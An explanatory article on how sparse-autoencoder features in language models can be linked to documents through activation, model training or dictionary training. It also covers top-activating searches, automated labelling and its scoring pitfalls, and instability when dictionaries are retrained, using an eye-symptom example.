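# Linking interpretability features to the training documents behind them

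## What a feature is, and three ways to link it to documents

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It runs on a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings are learned from text rather than chosen by programmers. Interpretability research tries to work out what this arithmetic does. Researchers often break a network's internal activity into features. A feature is a direction or unit in that activity that responds to a recognisable kind of content, such as legal citations, Arabic script or descriptions of eye trouble.

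Researchers who find a feature often want to know which documents it is linked to. A document can activate the feature in the trained model, it can have helped form the feature during training, or it can have affected the tool researchers used to find the feature. Each of these links needs its own evidence, and a list of passages that activate a feature is evidence only for the first.

### From text to activation vectors

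A model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters, and it generates one token at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the adjustable numbers used in its calculations. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model on a very large body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it can turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

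*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built a family of models from scratch. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on 50 or 100 billion more to learn to handle long inputs. Fine-tuning followed, using worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A document could affect a feature at any of these stages.

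When the trained model reads a passage, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. A neuron is a single unit of the network and supplies one number in this list, its activation at that token. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of content, which makes them hard to label, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in the list, such as six parts of the first to eight of the second and none of the third. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) write an activation vector as a constant plus a weighted sum of such directions. There can be far more directions than neurons, provided only a few are in use at any one token.

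### The sparse autoencoder

To find the directions, researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a shorter list of numbers. In a sparse autoencoder, the list can be longer than the input, but only a few of its entries can be nonzero (*Position*, 2025). Each entry is called a latent, or a "feature" once someone has given it a meaning.

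Call the activation vector $x$. The encoder computes the activation of latent $j$:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_j \cdot (x - b) + c_j\big)$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector that the network subtracts from every input, $w_j$ is a list of weights for this latent, and $c_j$ is a single number that works as a threshold. The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the results. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

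$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction belonging to latent $j$. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average, over the dictionary's training data:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term charges a price $\lambda$ for every unit of activation, which pushes most latents to zero. (This form assumes that each $d_j$ has length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each activation by the length of its direction instead, since otherwise the network could dodge the charge by using tiny activations and very long directions.)

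As a toy example, suppose that the model's activation vector at the token "floaters" is $x = (2.0, 2.5, 0.5)$ and that $b = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, so $x - b = (1.5, 2.0, 0)$. One latent, for eye symptoms, has $w = d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $c = -0.5$, so its activation is $0.9 + 1.6 - 0.5 = 2.0$. Another latent, for recipes, has $w = d = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$ and the same $c$. Its value before ReLU is $1.2 - 1.2 - 0.5 = -0.5$, which ReLU turns into zero. The reconstruction is $b + 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.7, 2.1, 0.5)$, which is close to $x$ but slightly smaller in the first two components.

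With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 0.25 for the error plus 2.0 for the activation, or 2.25 in total. An activation of 2.5 would rebuild the vector perfectly, but the loss would be higher, at 2.5. If we replace the eye-symptom latent with two others, one pointing along the first number and one along the second, the lowest possible loss is 3.0. If vectors like this one are common in the dictionary's training data, training will tend to produce a single latent for the combination. If they are rare, a single latent would reduce the overall loss very little, and the dictionary may use its limited number of latents for something else.

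Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Because up to about a third of the variance is unexplained, the absence of a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks that concept. A large dictionary can also contain many unused latents; about 65% of those in the largest one never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still combines a reconstruction term with a sparsity term and takes the dictionary's directions from the columns of the decoder.

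### An eye-symptom feature

For example, a dictionary might have a latent that is active on "floaters", "I've lost the side vision in my left eye" and "flashes of light", and zero on nearly everything else. Someone who reads these passages might label it "vision loss and floaters".

The feature is hypothetical, but researchers have found similar ones in real models. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists one from a dictionary for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that another language model, GPT-4o mini, labeled "terms related to vision and eye health". It also lists a latent from the much smaller Pythia-70M with a label about medical examinations of the eye. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features for visual deficits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder.

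Anatomy partly explains why one feature would cover both floaters and loss of vision, which are quite different experiences. Brady's *Floaters*, written for clinicians in the Merck Manuals, describes how the vitreous humour, the gel that fills the eye, can shrink with age and pull away from the retina, most often between 50 and 75. The pulling stimulates the retina, and the brain interprets the signal as light. Once the gel has separated completely, the person sees more floaters. Sometimes the pulling tears the retina, fluid leaks in behind the tear, and the retina detaches. The patient may then notice what Brady calls a "moving curtain of vision loss".

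Floaters alone are rarely serious, but floaters with flashes or lost vision warrant a visit to an ophthalmologist. Anyone writing responsibly about one of these symptoms therefore has to mention the others, so they appear together in patient leaflets and in forum posts by worried people who have read the leaflets. The terms co-occur because of both the disease and the medical advice, and learning this pattern helps a model predict the next token.

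### Three links between a document and a feature

Take one document, say Brady's page, and one feature, the eye-symptom feature. "This document is linked to this feature" could mean any of the following:

- The *activation link*: the document makes the feature respond when the model reads it.
- The *model-origin link*: training the model on the document helped to create or change what the feature represents.
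- The *dictionary-origin link*: training the dictionary on the document helped to create or change the latent.

Anyone with access to the model and the dictionary can check the activation link in seconds by running the text through both. People often offer it as evidence for the other two links, probably because it is so easy to check.

A document written after a model was trained can activate the model's features, but it can't have helped form them. Brady's page has a revision date of October 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024. The page may well activate that model's visual-deficit features, but text added in the revision can't have shaped them. An older version of the page might have. A new leaflet that a clinic writes next week can activate the features of every existing model without any version of it having shaped them.

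A document can activate a feature for visual deficits without mentioning the eye. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt didn't contain the word. They in turn activated features for visual deficits, a warning sign of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its associated symptoms also switched off. The activation link therefore records what the model computes when it reads a text, which can include concepts the text never mentions.

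A document can have a model-origin link to a feature without having an activation link. Suppose the model's training data included reviews of phones with "retina" screens. Early in training, the direction for eye symptoms might respond to every use of "retina", and training on the phone reviews would push the model to distinguish the two senses. In the finished model, the feature would stay at zero on those reviews, even though they helped narrow it to eye symptoms. A search for text that activates the feature would therefore not find them. If the dictionary's training data did not include the reviews, they would have no dictionary-origin link either.

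A document can shape a dictionary's latents without affecting the model, because training a dictionary doesn't change the model's weights. For example, a forum thread about the jagged lines people see during a migraine might be posted after the model was trained and then included in the dictionary's training data. Halfway through that training, the thread activates a latent for eye symptoms. Later, another latent starts responding to migraines instead, and the eye-symptom latent narrows to retinal problems. The thread helped shape what the eye-symptom latent responds to, even though it no longer activates that latent and was never in the model's training data.

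The last two cases are invented, but Templeton and colleagues report a real example of one link without the other. They trained their dictionary on text alone, but its features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and other subjects also responded to relevant images. Those images have an activation link to the features but cannot have a dictionary-origin link.

The dictionary's training data matter most when someone interprets a mixed feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two true features are always active together in the activations the dictionary learns from, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, a model might represent "floaters" and "vision loss" separately, but a dictionary trained only on ophthalmology leaflets, where the two were always active together, could still merge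 them into one latent. An observer might then conclude that the model combines the two concepts, when the combination came from the leaflets.

### Three bodies of text, and who can read them

Each link points to a different body of text. The model's training data are all the text that developers used to set the model's weights, including text used for fine-tuning. The dictionary's training data are the text that researchers ran through the finished model to collect activation vectors for training the sparse autoencoder. The reference corpus is any text that someone searches to find passages that activate a feature.

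The model's training data, the dictionary's training data and the reference corpus can overlap, and their relationship differs between studies. Bricken and colleagues trained a small model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and trained its dictionary on 8 billion activation vectors, so the dictionary's training covered at most 8% of the model's training tokens. Templeton and colleagues took their example passages from the dictionary's training data, so that data was also the reference corpus. Lindsey and colleagues took theirs from open source datasets, so a passage shown beside a Claude 3.5 Haiku feature is not evidence that Anthropic trained the model on that passage.

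Neuronpedia lists the reference corpus for the Llama eye-health latent as 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from SlimPajama, another public collection, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. It lists the latent as active on 0.001% of tokens, which would leave around thirty active tokens for judging what the latent means.

Outsiders can always choose a reference corpus, and they can choose the dictionary's training data if they train their own dictionary, but they usually lack the model's training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI developers on a hundred-point scale. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Developers that publish a model's weights don't necessarily disclose its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all offer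 their flagship models for download, averaged 30 on the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with its data recipe.

Companies have reasons not to disclose what they train on. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points to copyright lawsuits, which give companies an incentive to be vague, and to xAI's argument in court that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. California and the European Union now require developers to describe their training data, but only in summary. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists broad sources, such as publicly available data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers, and gives the scale as trillions of tokens. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows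 the European rules, describes types and quantities of data. Readers can't tell from such general descriptions whether the training data included a particular page about floaters, let alone how often.

Fully open models remove this obstacle. In its release post for the *Olmo 3* family, Ai2 uses the term for models whose training data, code and weights are all public, and lists Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as other examples. Ettinger and colleagues released the tokens they trained the models on, the larger pools they drew those tokens from, the fine-tuning data, and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. With Olmo 3, a researcher can search the training data for Brady's page and find out whether it is there.

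If a page was not in the training data, it was not a direct source of the feature, though copies or paraphrases of it may have been. Finding the page in the data shows only that it could have shaped the feature, as could every other eye-related page in several trillion tokens. To learn whether it did, researchers have to estimate the page's contribution or train the model again without it, and repeating a full run is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips and cost 2.75 million US dollars at rental prices.

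Smaller open models make that kind of experiment feasible for a university. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data and 1,707 checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight chips.

Outside researchers have already used such releases to trace a model's ability back to its training data. In August 2026, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* described work by Glenn Matlin and a co-author, who found that writing rich in dialogue and personal relationships had an outsized influence on a model's social reasoning. An ability like social reasoning, however, is a much broader target than a single feature for floaters.

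## Searching for the documents that activate a feature most

Researchers name most features by running a large collection of text through the model, finding the passages where each feature responds most strongly, and reading them. This method doesn't require access to the training data and can be almost entirely automated, but its results are easy to overinterpret.

### How the search works

The researcher splits a reference corpus into passages and runs the model on each one. At every token, the encoder formula turns the model's activation vector into a single number, the latent's activation. This number is zero at nearly every token.

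To rank documents, the researcher has to reduce these numbers to one score per document. The usual choices are the maximum and the mean. For a document $D$ with $n$ tokens,

$$s_{\max}(D) = \max_t f_j(x_t), \qquad s_{\text{mean}}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t f_j(x_t)$$

Ranking documents by their maximum activation can give the opposite order from ranking them by their mean. Suppose a 1,000-token leaflet on retinal detachment has 40 active tokens, each at 2.0, giving it a maximum of 2.0 and a mean of 0.08. A 1,000-token chapter of a novel, in which someone complains once about floaters, has a single active token at 6.0, giving it a maximum of 6.0 and a mean of 0.006. The chapter ranks first by maximum, but the leaflet ranks first by mean. The maximum is better for finding clear examples to use when naming the feature. The mean is better for finding documents that are mostly about the subject, though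 it gives a low score to a long document with one relevant page.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a viewer that sorts documents into bins by a feature's maximum activation in each document. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) ranks features rather than documents, by taking each feature's maximum activation over the tokens of each prompt and then the mean of those maximums over all the prompts.

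Next, the researcher keeps the top-scoring passages and, ideally, a sample of weaker ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. A person or a language model then reads the passages and writes a label for the feature. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 wrote many of the site's labels from the top activations. A newer Neuronpedia method, *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the labelling model 24 tokens around each peak activation and ten tokens that the feature makes the model under study more likely to write.

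Finally, someone should test the label on text that wasn't used to write it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the standard test, in which a language model reads the label and predicts whether the latent is active on each held-out passage. The score is the fraction of predictions that are correct.

This test's difficulty depends on the inactive passages. If they are chosen at random, most passages for an eye-symptom latent will be about unrelated topics such as football or tax, and even a label as vague as "something medical" will score well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. For the eye-symptom latent, these might be about cataract surgery or hearing loss.

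Automated labelling began with neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Over 1,000 of the labels, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that the latents of sparse autoencoders were much more interpretable than neurons.

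### Eye features on Neuronpedia

GPT-2 small is an old model with 124 million parameters that interpretability researchers have studied heavily. Joseph Bloom trained a dictionary of about 25,000 latents for each of its layers and published them with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Latent 11467 in the layer 10 dictionary has two automatic labels on Neuronpedia. One is "phrases related to vision impairment and its causes", and the other adds physical conditions of the eyes. The latent is active on 0.509% of tokens. Bloom counted an average of about 54 active latents per token in that dictionary, so the average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens, less than half as often as this one.

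The page also lists the tokens that the latent promotes, among them "retina", "blindness", "infrared" and "telescopes". These come from the latent's direction and the model's weights, and no passage of text is involved. Before a model writes a token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Each candidate token $t$ has a vector $u_t$ that the model uses to compute its logit. When latent $j$ is active, its direct contribution to that logit is roughly

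$$f_j(x)\,(d_j \cdot u_t)$$

The toy eye-symptom latent from earlier has direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and activation 2.0. If the vector for "retina" is $(1, 1, 0)$, the latent adds $2.0 \times 1.4 = 2.8$ to the logit for "retina", which multiplies the odds of that word by about 16 if the other logits stay the same. The calculation leaves out anything that later layers do with the latent, so it is more reliable near the end of the network.

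The text a latent fires on can be quite different from the words it promotes. Latent 11467 promotes "infrared" and "telescopes", which have little to do with losing one's sight. It might stand for something broader, to do with seeing and light, or its direction might only happen to lie close to the vectors for optical words. To find out whether it fires on text about telescopes, one has to run such text through the model. Neuronpedia lets visitors do this with any text.

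The label and the promoted tokens differ more sharply for a latent from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Its Neuronpedia label is about urgent medical advice and eye symptoms, but its most promoted tokens include "consult", "visit", "doctor" and "seek", and none of the top ten mentions the eye. Someone who saw only these tokens would probably call it a "see a doctor" feature. The difference makes sense because the model predicts the next token, and a description of sudden flashes and floaters often comes before advice to see a doctor.

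| Model and latent | Subject of the automatic labels | Tokens active | Some promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 10, 11467 | vision impairment, eye conditions | 0.509% | retina, blindness, infrared, telescopes |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11, 6742 | eye health; eye safety during an eclipse | 0.554% | ocular, lenses, telescope, magnification |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18, 10952 | eye health and conditions; eyes or vision | 0.499% | eye, ocular, cornea, lens |
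| Gemma 2 9B, layer 33, 8791 | urgent medical advice, eye symptoms | 0.418% | consult, visit, doctor, seek |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 34, 45727 | retinal detachment and vitrectomy | 0.093% | detachment, buckle, retinal, Keith |
| Pythia-70M, layer 2, 24111 | eye examinations | 3.772% | through, via, citation punctuation |

The Gemma 2 27B latent may be the closest of these to the floaters example. A vitrectomy is surgery to remove the vitreous gel, and a "buckle" is a band that surgeons fit around the eye to treat a detached retina. "Keith" is harder to explain, though one scale for grading eye damage from high blood pressure has that name. Neuronpedia lists the latent as active on fewer than one token in a thousand. It comes from a dictionary about eight times the size of the other two Gemma dictionaries, and larger dictionaries tend to have narrower latents.

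Different labelling models can describe the same latent differently. On Neuronpedia, the layer 11 latent has a label from GPT-3.5 Turbo about eye health and vision, and one from GPT-4o mini that mentions watching an eclipse. Another latent there has one label about "vision and hearing" and another about "vision and visual impairment". The first may be better, because the latent promotes "impaired" and "impairment", which follow both "visually" and "hearing". Neuronpedia's three labels for the Gemma 2 2B latent, each from a different model, more or less agree.

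### A feature for adding 6 and 9

A list of top passages can be accurate and still mislead the reader. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helped the model add 36 and 59. It responds when the model is adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and it leads to features for a sum ending in 5. But very few of the passages that activated it in ordinary text contained sums. They included tables of astronomical measurements, a table of monthly costs, and many citations of journal articles.

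The researchers worked out which number came next at each point where the feature was active in these passages, instead of choosing a tempting label such as "academic citations" or "numbers in tables". In the astronomical table, an observation had started at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model was about to predict that it ended at minute 45. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year of publication.

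Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, and the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the arithmetic requires. This is much better evidence that the feature adds 6 and 9 than any number of citations would be. The documents in the list had no common subject but shared a calculation that did not appear in their text.

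### What the strongest passages leave out

The top passages are a tiny part of what the latent responds to, even when the label fits all of them. Neuronpedia lists a reference corpus of about 3.1 million tokens for the layer 11 dictionary in Bloom's release. If latent 11467 is active on 0.509% of that corpus, it is active on about 16,000 tokens. Ten top passages would show only ten peak activations. The other active tokens could be weaker mentions of eye trouble, or something else.

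The Pythia-70M latent in the table is probably a case of the latter. Its label is about eye examinations, but Neuronpedia lists it as active on 3.772% of tokens, and eye examinations can't account for that much of a general text collection. The tokens it promotes include combinations such as a comma, a square bracket and an "@" sign, which open a citation in one common markup format. Perhaps the latent has to do with scientific writing and was most active on text about eye examinations. Bloom warns that latents active on more than 1% of tokens seem mostly uninterpretable, and that top-activating examples "can be very misleading".

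Short excerpts can also omit the context that explains why a feature activated. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an "eye" feature that also responds to eyes in pictures made of keyboard characters. It activates on an "@" sign used as an eye only if the preceding lines have begun to draw a face. A labelling model given only the "@" and the characters around it might label this a punctuation feature.

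A single excerpt can make a latent seem to respond to a subject when it responds to a spelling. For one latent from Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia shows a fragment of a list of symptoms, "Sweating" followed by "Shakiness". The label, which draws on more passages, is a list of words that start with "Shak": "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira". Another latent activated most strongly on unrelated words such as "Lookout", "locked" and "DIAG", and the labelling model filled its label field with lengthy reasoning.

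Label scores don't reliably reveal these problems. In a popular kind of test, described in Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit the label. In passages where the feature is inactive, the marks fall on random tokens. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines data for this test and finds that a simple rule can get almost every item right without using the label. It only has to count the marks, provided it is told how many the inactive passages carry. A high score is therefore evidence for the label only if the judge beats every rule that ignores the label on the same items. The scores behind published rankings of features mean less than they seem to, though this doesn't show that the rankings are wrong.

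The scores also depend on which passages the labelling model is given. In one experiment, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) made five random draws of ten passages from a latent's top hundred and produced a new label and score for each draw. The paper concludes that such choices dominate the variance in label scores. The choice of corpus also determines which latents can be scored, because the labelling model has no passages to read for a latent that never fires in the corpus.

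### Features that miss similar text

A label that correctly describes everything a latent fires on can still be too broad. A latent labelled "vision loss and floaters" might fire on some descriptions of floaters but not on others that look the same to a reader.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent activates on new texts similar to those that already activate it. For each latent, they collected 15 activating passages, ten from the top and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1 mini and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They deliberately didn't give the model a label for the latent, because if a latent fails to activate on text written from a label, the label may be wrong.

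They tested a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the new texts. For 23 latents, sensitivity was 0.2 or less. An eye-symptom latent with a sensitivity of 0.2 would activate on only two of ten new descriptions of floaters.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the latents had failed to activate because GPT-4.1 mini wrote poor imitations. They had people compare 62 of the failed texts with real activating passages, without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, against 83% for other real examples, which indicates that the imitations were good and the latents missed them.

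Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause is that a narrow latent can activate in place of a broad one on some of the text that fits both. For example, if a dictionary has a separate latent for retinal detachment, the general eye-symptom latent may not activate on passages about retinal detachment, where a reader would most expect it to.

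These figures describe only latents that met the test's requirements. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 latents from the million-latent dictionary and kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 examples in two million tokens and still responded to shortened passages. This mostly excluded rare latents and those that depend on long contexts, which could have a higher or lower rate of poor sensitivity.

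A document that doesn't activate the eye-symptom feature may therefore still be about eye symptoms, and the model may still represent that subject, perhaps with a different latent.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The reference corpus can change what a unit seems to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied the vector that BERT, an early language model from Google, produces for a whole sentence. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each collection that activated a given neuron most.

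The sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer site, that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a Wikipedia collection were about historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each set seemed to show clearly what the neuron meant, but each suggested a different meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the neurons they examined.

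Both annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 82% of randomly chosen directions, which nobody would expect to mean anything. The rate was 80% for neurons and 14% for sets of ten random sentences. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit is meaningful.

They explain this by the geometry of the vector space. Sentences from one collection occupy their own region, and within that region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction in the region will often be neighbours, and so tend to resemble each other. In another collection's region, the furthest sentences are a different group of neighbours with a different theme.

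The result is probably weaker for sparse autoencoders. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so every collection has a top ten, whereas a latent is zero on most text and may be zero on a whole collection. But a narrow corpus can still mislead. Suppose a latent activates on any warning to see a doctor soon. In a corpus of ophthalmology leaflets, all its top passages would be about flashes, floaters and lost vision, and the natural label would be "eye symptoms". A search of general medical text would also find warnings about chest pain, showing that the label is too narrow.

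Researchers still disagree about which text to use. In November 2026, after the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed, testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which prompts and documents that conclusion was based on. The post suggests trying stranger text, such as gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, because an explanation that holds only for familiar text is little use for predicting what a model will do in new situations.

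### Descriptions from weights and effects

Searching several corpora and sampling weak activations both help, but they still describe a feature only by the text it activates on. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) instead derives two lists of tokens for each latent from the model's weights, without using a corpus. The first list comes from comparing the latent's encoder weights with the vectors for input tokens, and it indicates what activates the latent. The second comes from comparing the latent's decoder direction with the vectors for output tokens, and it gives the tokens the latent promotes.

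The lists of promoted tokens are informative for only some latents. In two Gemma 2 models, the tokens formed a coherent group for about a quarter of the latents, averaged over layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the early layers to more than half in the last one. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. One of their criteria is similar spelling, so a list like "retina", "infrared" and "telescopes" could fail even though a person can see the theme.

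They then tested the lists in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by setting latents to zero on the passages that activated them most and measuring the change in the logit of each latent's top promoted token. Removing a latent with a coherent list had a larger effect than removing a comparable latent without one in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for latents with coherent lists and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents.

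Promoted tokens can also mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features in an Anthropic model that both fire on the word "green", have similar top passages and promote mostly "green" tokens. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the second did not change this answer, but it did change the model's answer to a question about the numerical code that programmers use for green. The second feature concerns such colour codes. The difference between the two features was visible in the later features that each feeds into.

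To test whether this generalised, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features to try to identify that one. A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 with top passages alone, which is hardly better than guessing. It scored 0.446 with promoted tokens added, 0.381 with the later features added instead, and 0.355 with all three. The groups were difficult by design, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

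Paulo and colleagues use this idea to score labels. In their method, intervention scoring, they rate a label by how well it accounts for the effects of changing the feature. The method explains some features that the usual scores miss.

### From top passages to a guess about origin

With these checks, a search can establish an activation link quite firmly, but it provides much less evidence about where the feature came from. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had received at least three points of approval. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, OpenAI never released the collection. Bloom trained the dictionaries on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, and Neuronpedia also lists OpenWebText as the reference corpus for the layer 11 dictionary.

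Suppose the passage that most strongly activates latent 11467 is from a news story about a detached retina. The story is in OpenWebText, so it may have been part of the text used to train the dictionary, though a second dictionary trained on the same model might not contain this latent. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the story was also in WebText, the model's training data. A Wikipedia article about the retina might activate the latent just as strongly, but according to Hugging Face, OpenAI removed every Wikipedia page from the training data, so the article could have shaped the model only if a copy came from another site.

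The top passages only suggest a hypothesis, for example that news stories and health pages about losing one's sight helped to form the feature. The documents that contributed most to forming it are not necessarily the ones that activate it most. Even a search of a fully open model's own training data would miss documents like the phone reviews that mention "retina" screens.

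## What changes when the feature dictionary is trained again

Latent 11467 comes from a dictionary that Bloom trained once. If a second dictionary for the same layer of GPT-2 small had no similar latent, latent 11467 might reflect the first dictionary's training more than the model. Researchers check for this by training the dictionary again with one thing changed, such as the random seed, the number of latents or the text. The model's weights stay the same, so any difference between the dictionaries must come from their training.

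### How to tell whether a latent has come back

With a new seed, the numbering of latents is arbitrary, so latent 11467 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 11467 in another. Researchers compare the latents' directions instead, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

This is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

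Suppose the original dictionary has a latent for eye symptoms with direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and one for migraines with direction $(1, 0, 0)$. The retrained dictionary has latent P with direction $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and latent Q with direction $(0, 0, 1)$. All four directions have length 1, so the similarity between any two is their dot product. It is $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$ between eye symptoms and P, 0.8 between migraines and P, and zero between Q and either original latent.

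If each latent is matched to its nearest neighbour, eye symptoms and migraines both match P. One-to-one matching allows P only one partner and selects the pairing with the highest total similarity. Matching eye symptoms to P and migraines to Q gives a total of 0.96, and the reverse gives 0.8, so eye symptoms is matched to P. With a threshold of 0.7, the eye-symptom latent counts as having reappeared and the migraine latent does not. For dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing.

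The choice between the two rules makes little difference in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tried both on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) and got nearly identical sets of matched latents. The threshold matters more. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, because two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space almost always have a similarity within about 0.1 of zero. But it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, so matched latents can still differ noticeably.

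### A new seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, which sets a dictionary's initial random weights. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched those of the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

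They then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had convincing labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in another dictionary, at a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A latent can therefore have a clear meaning and still disappear when someone trains the dictionary again.

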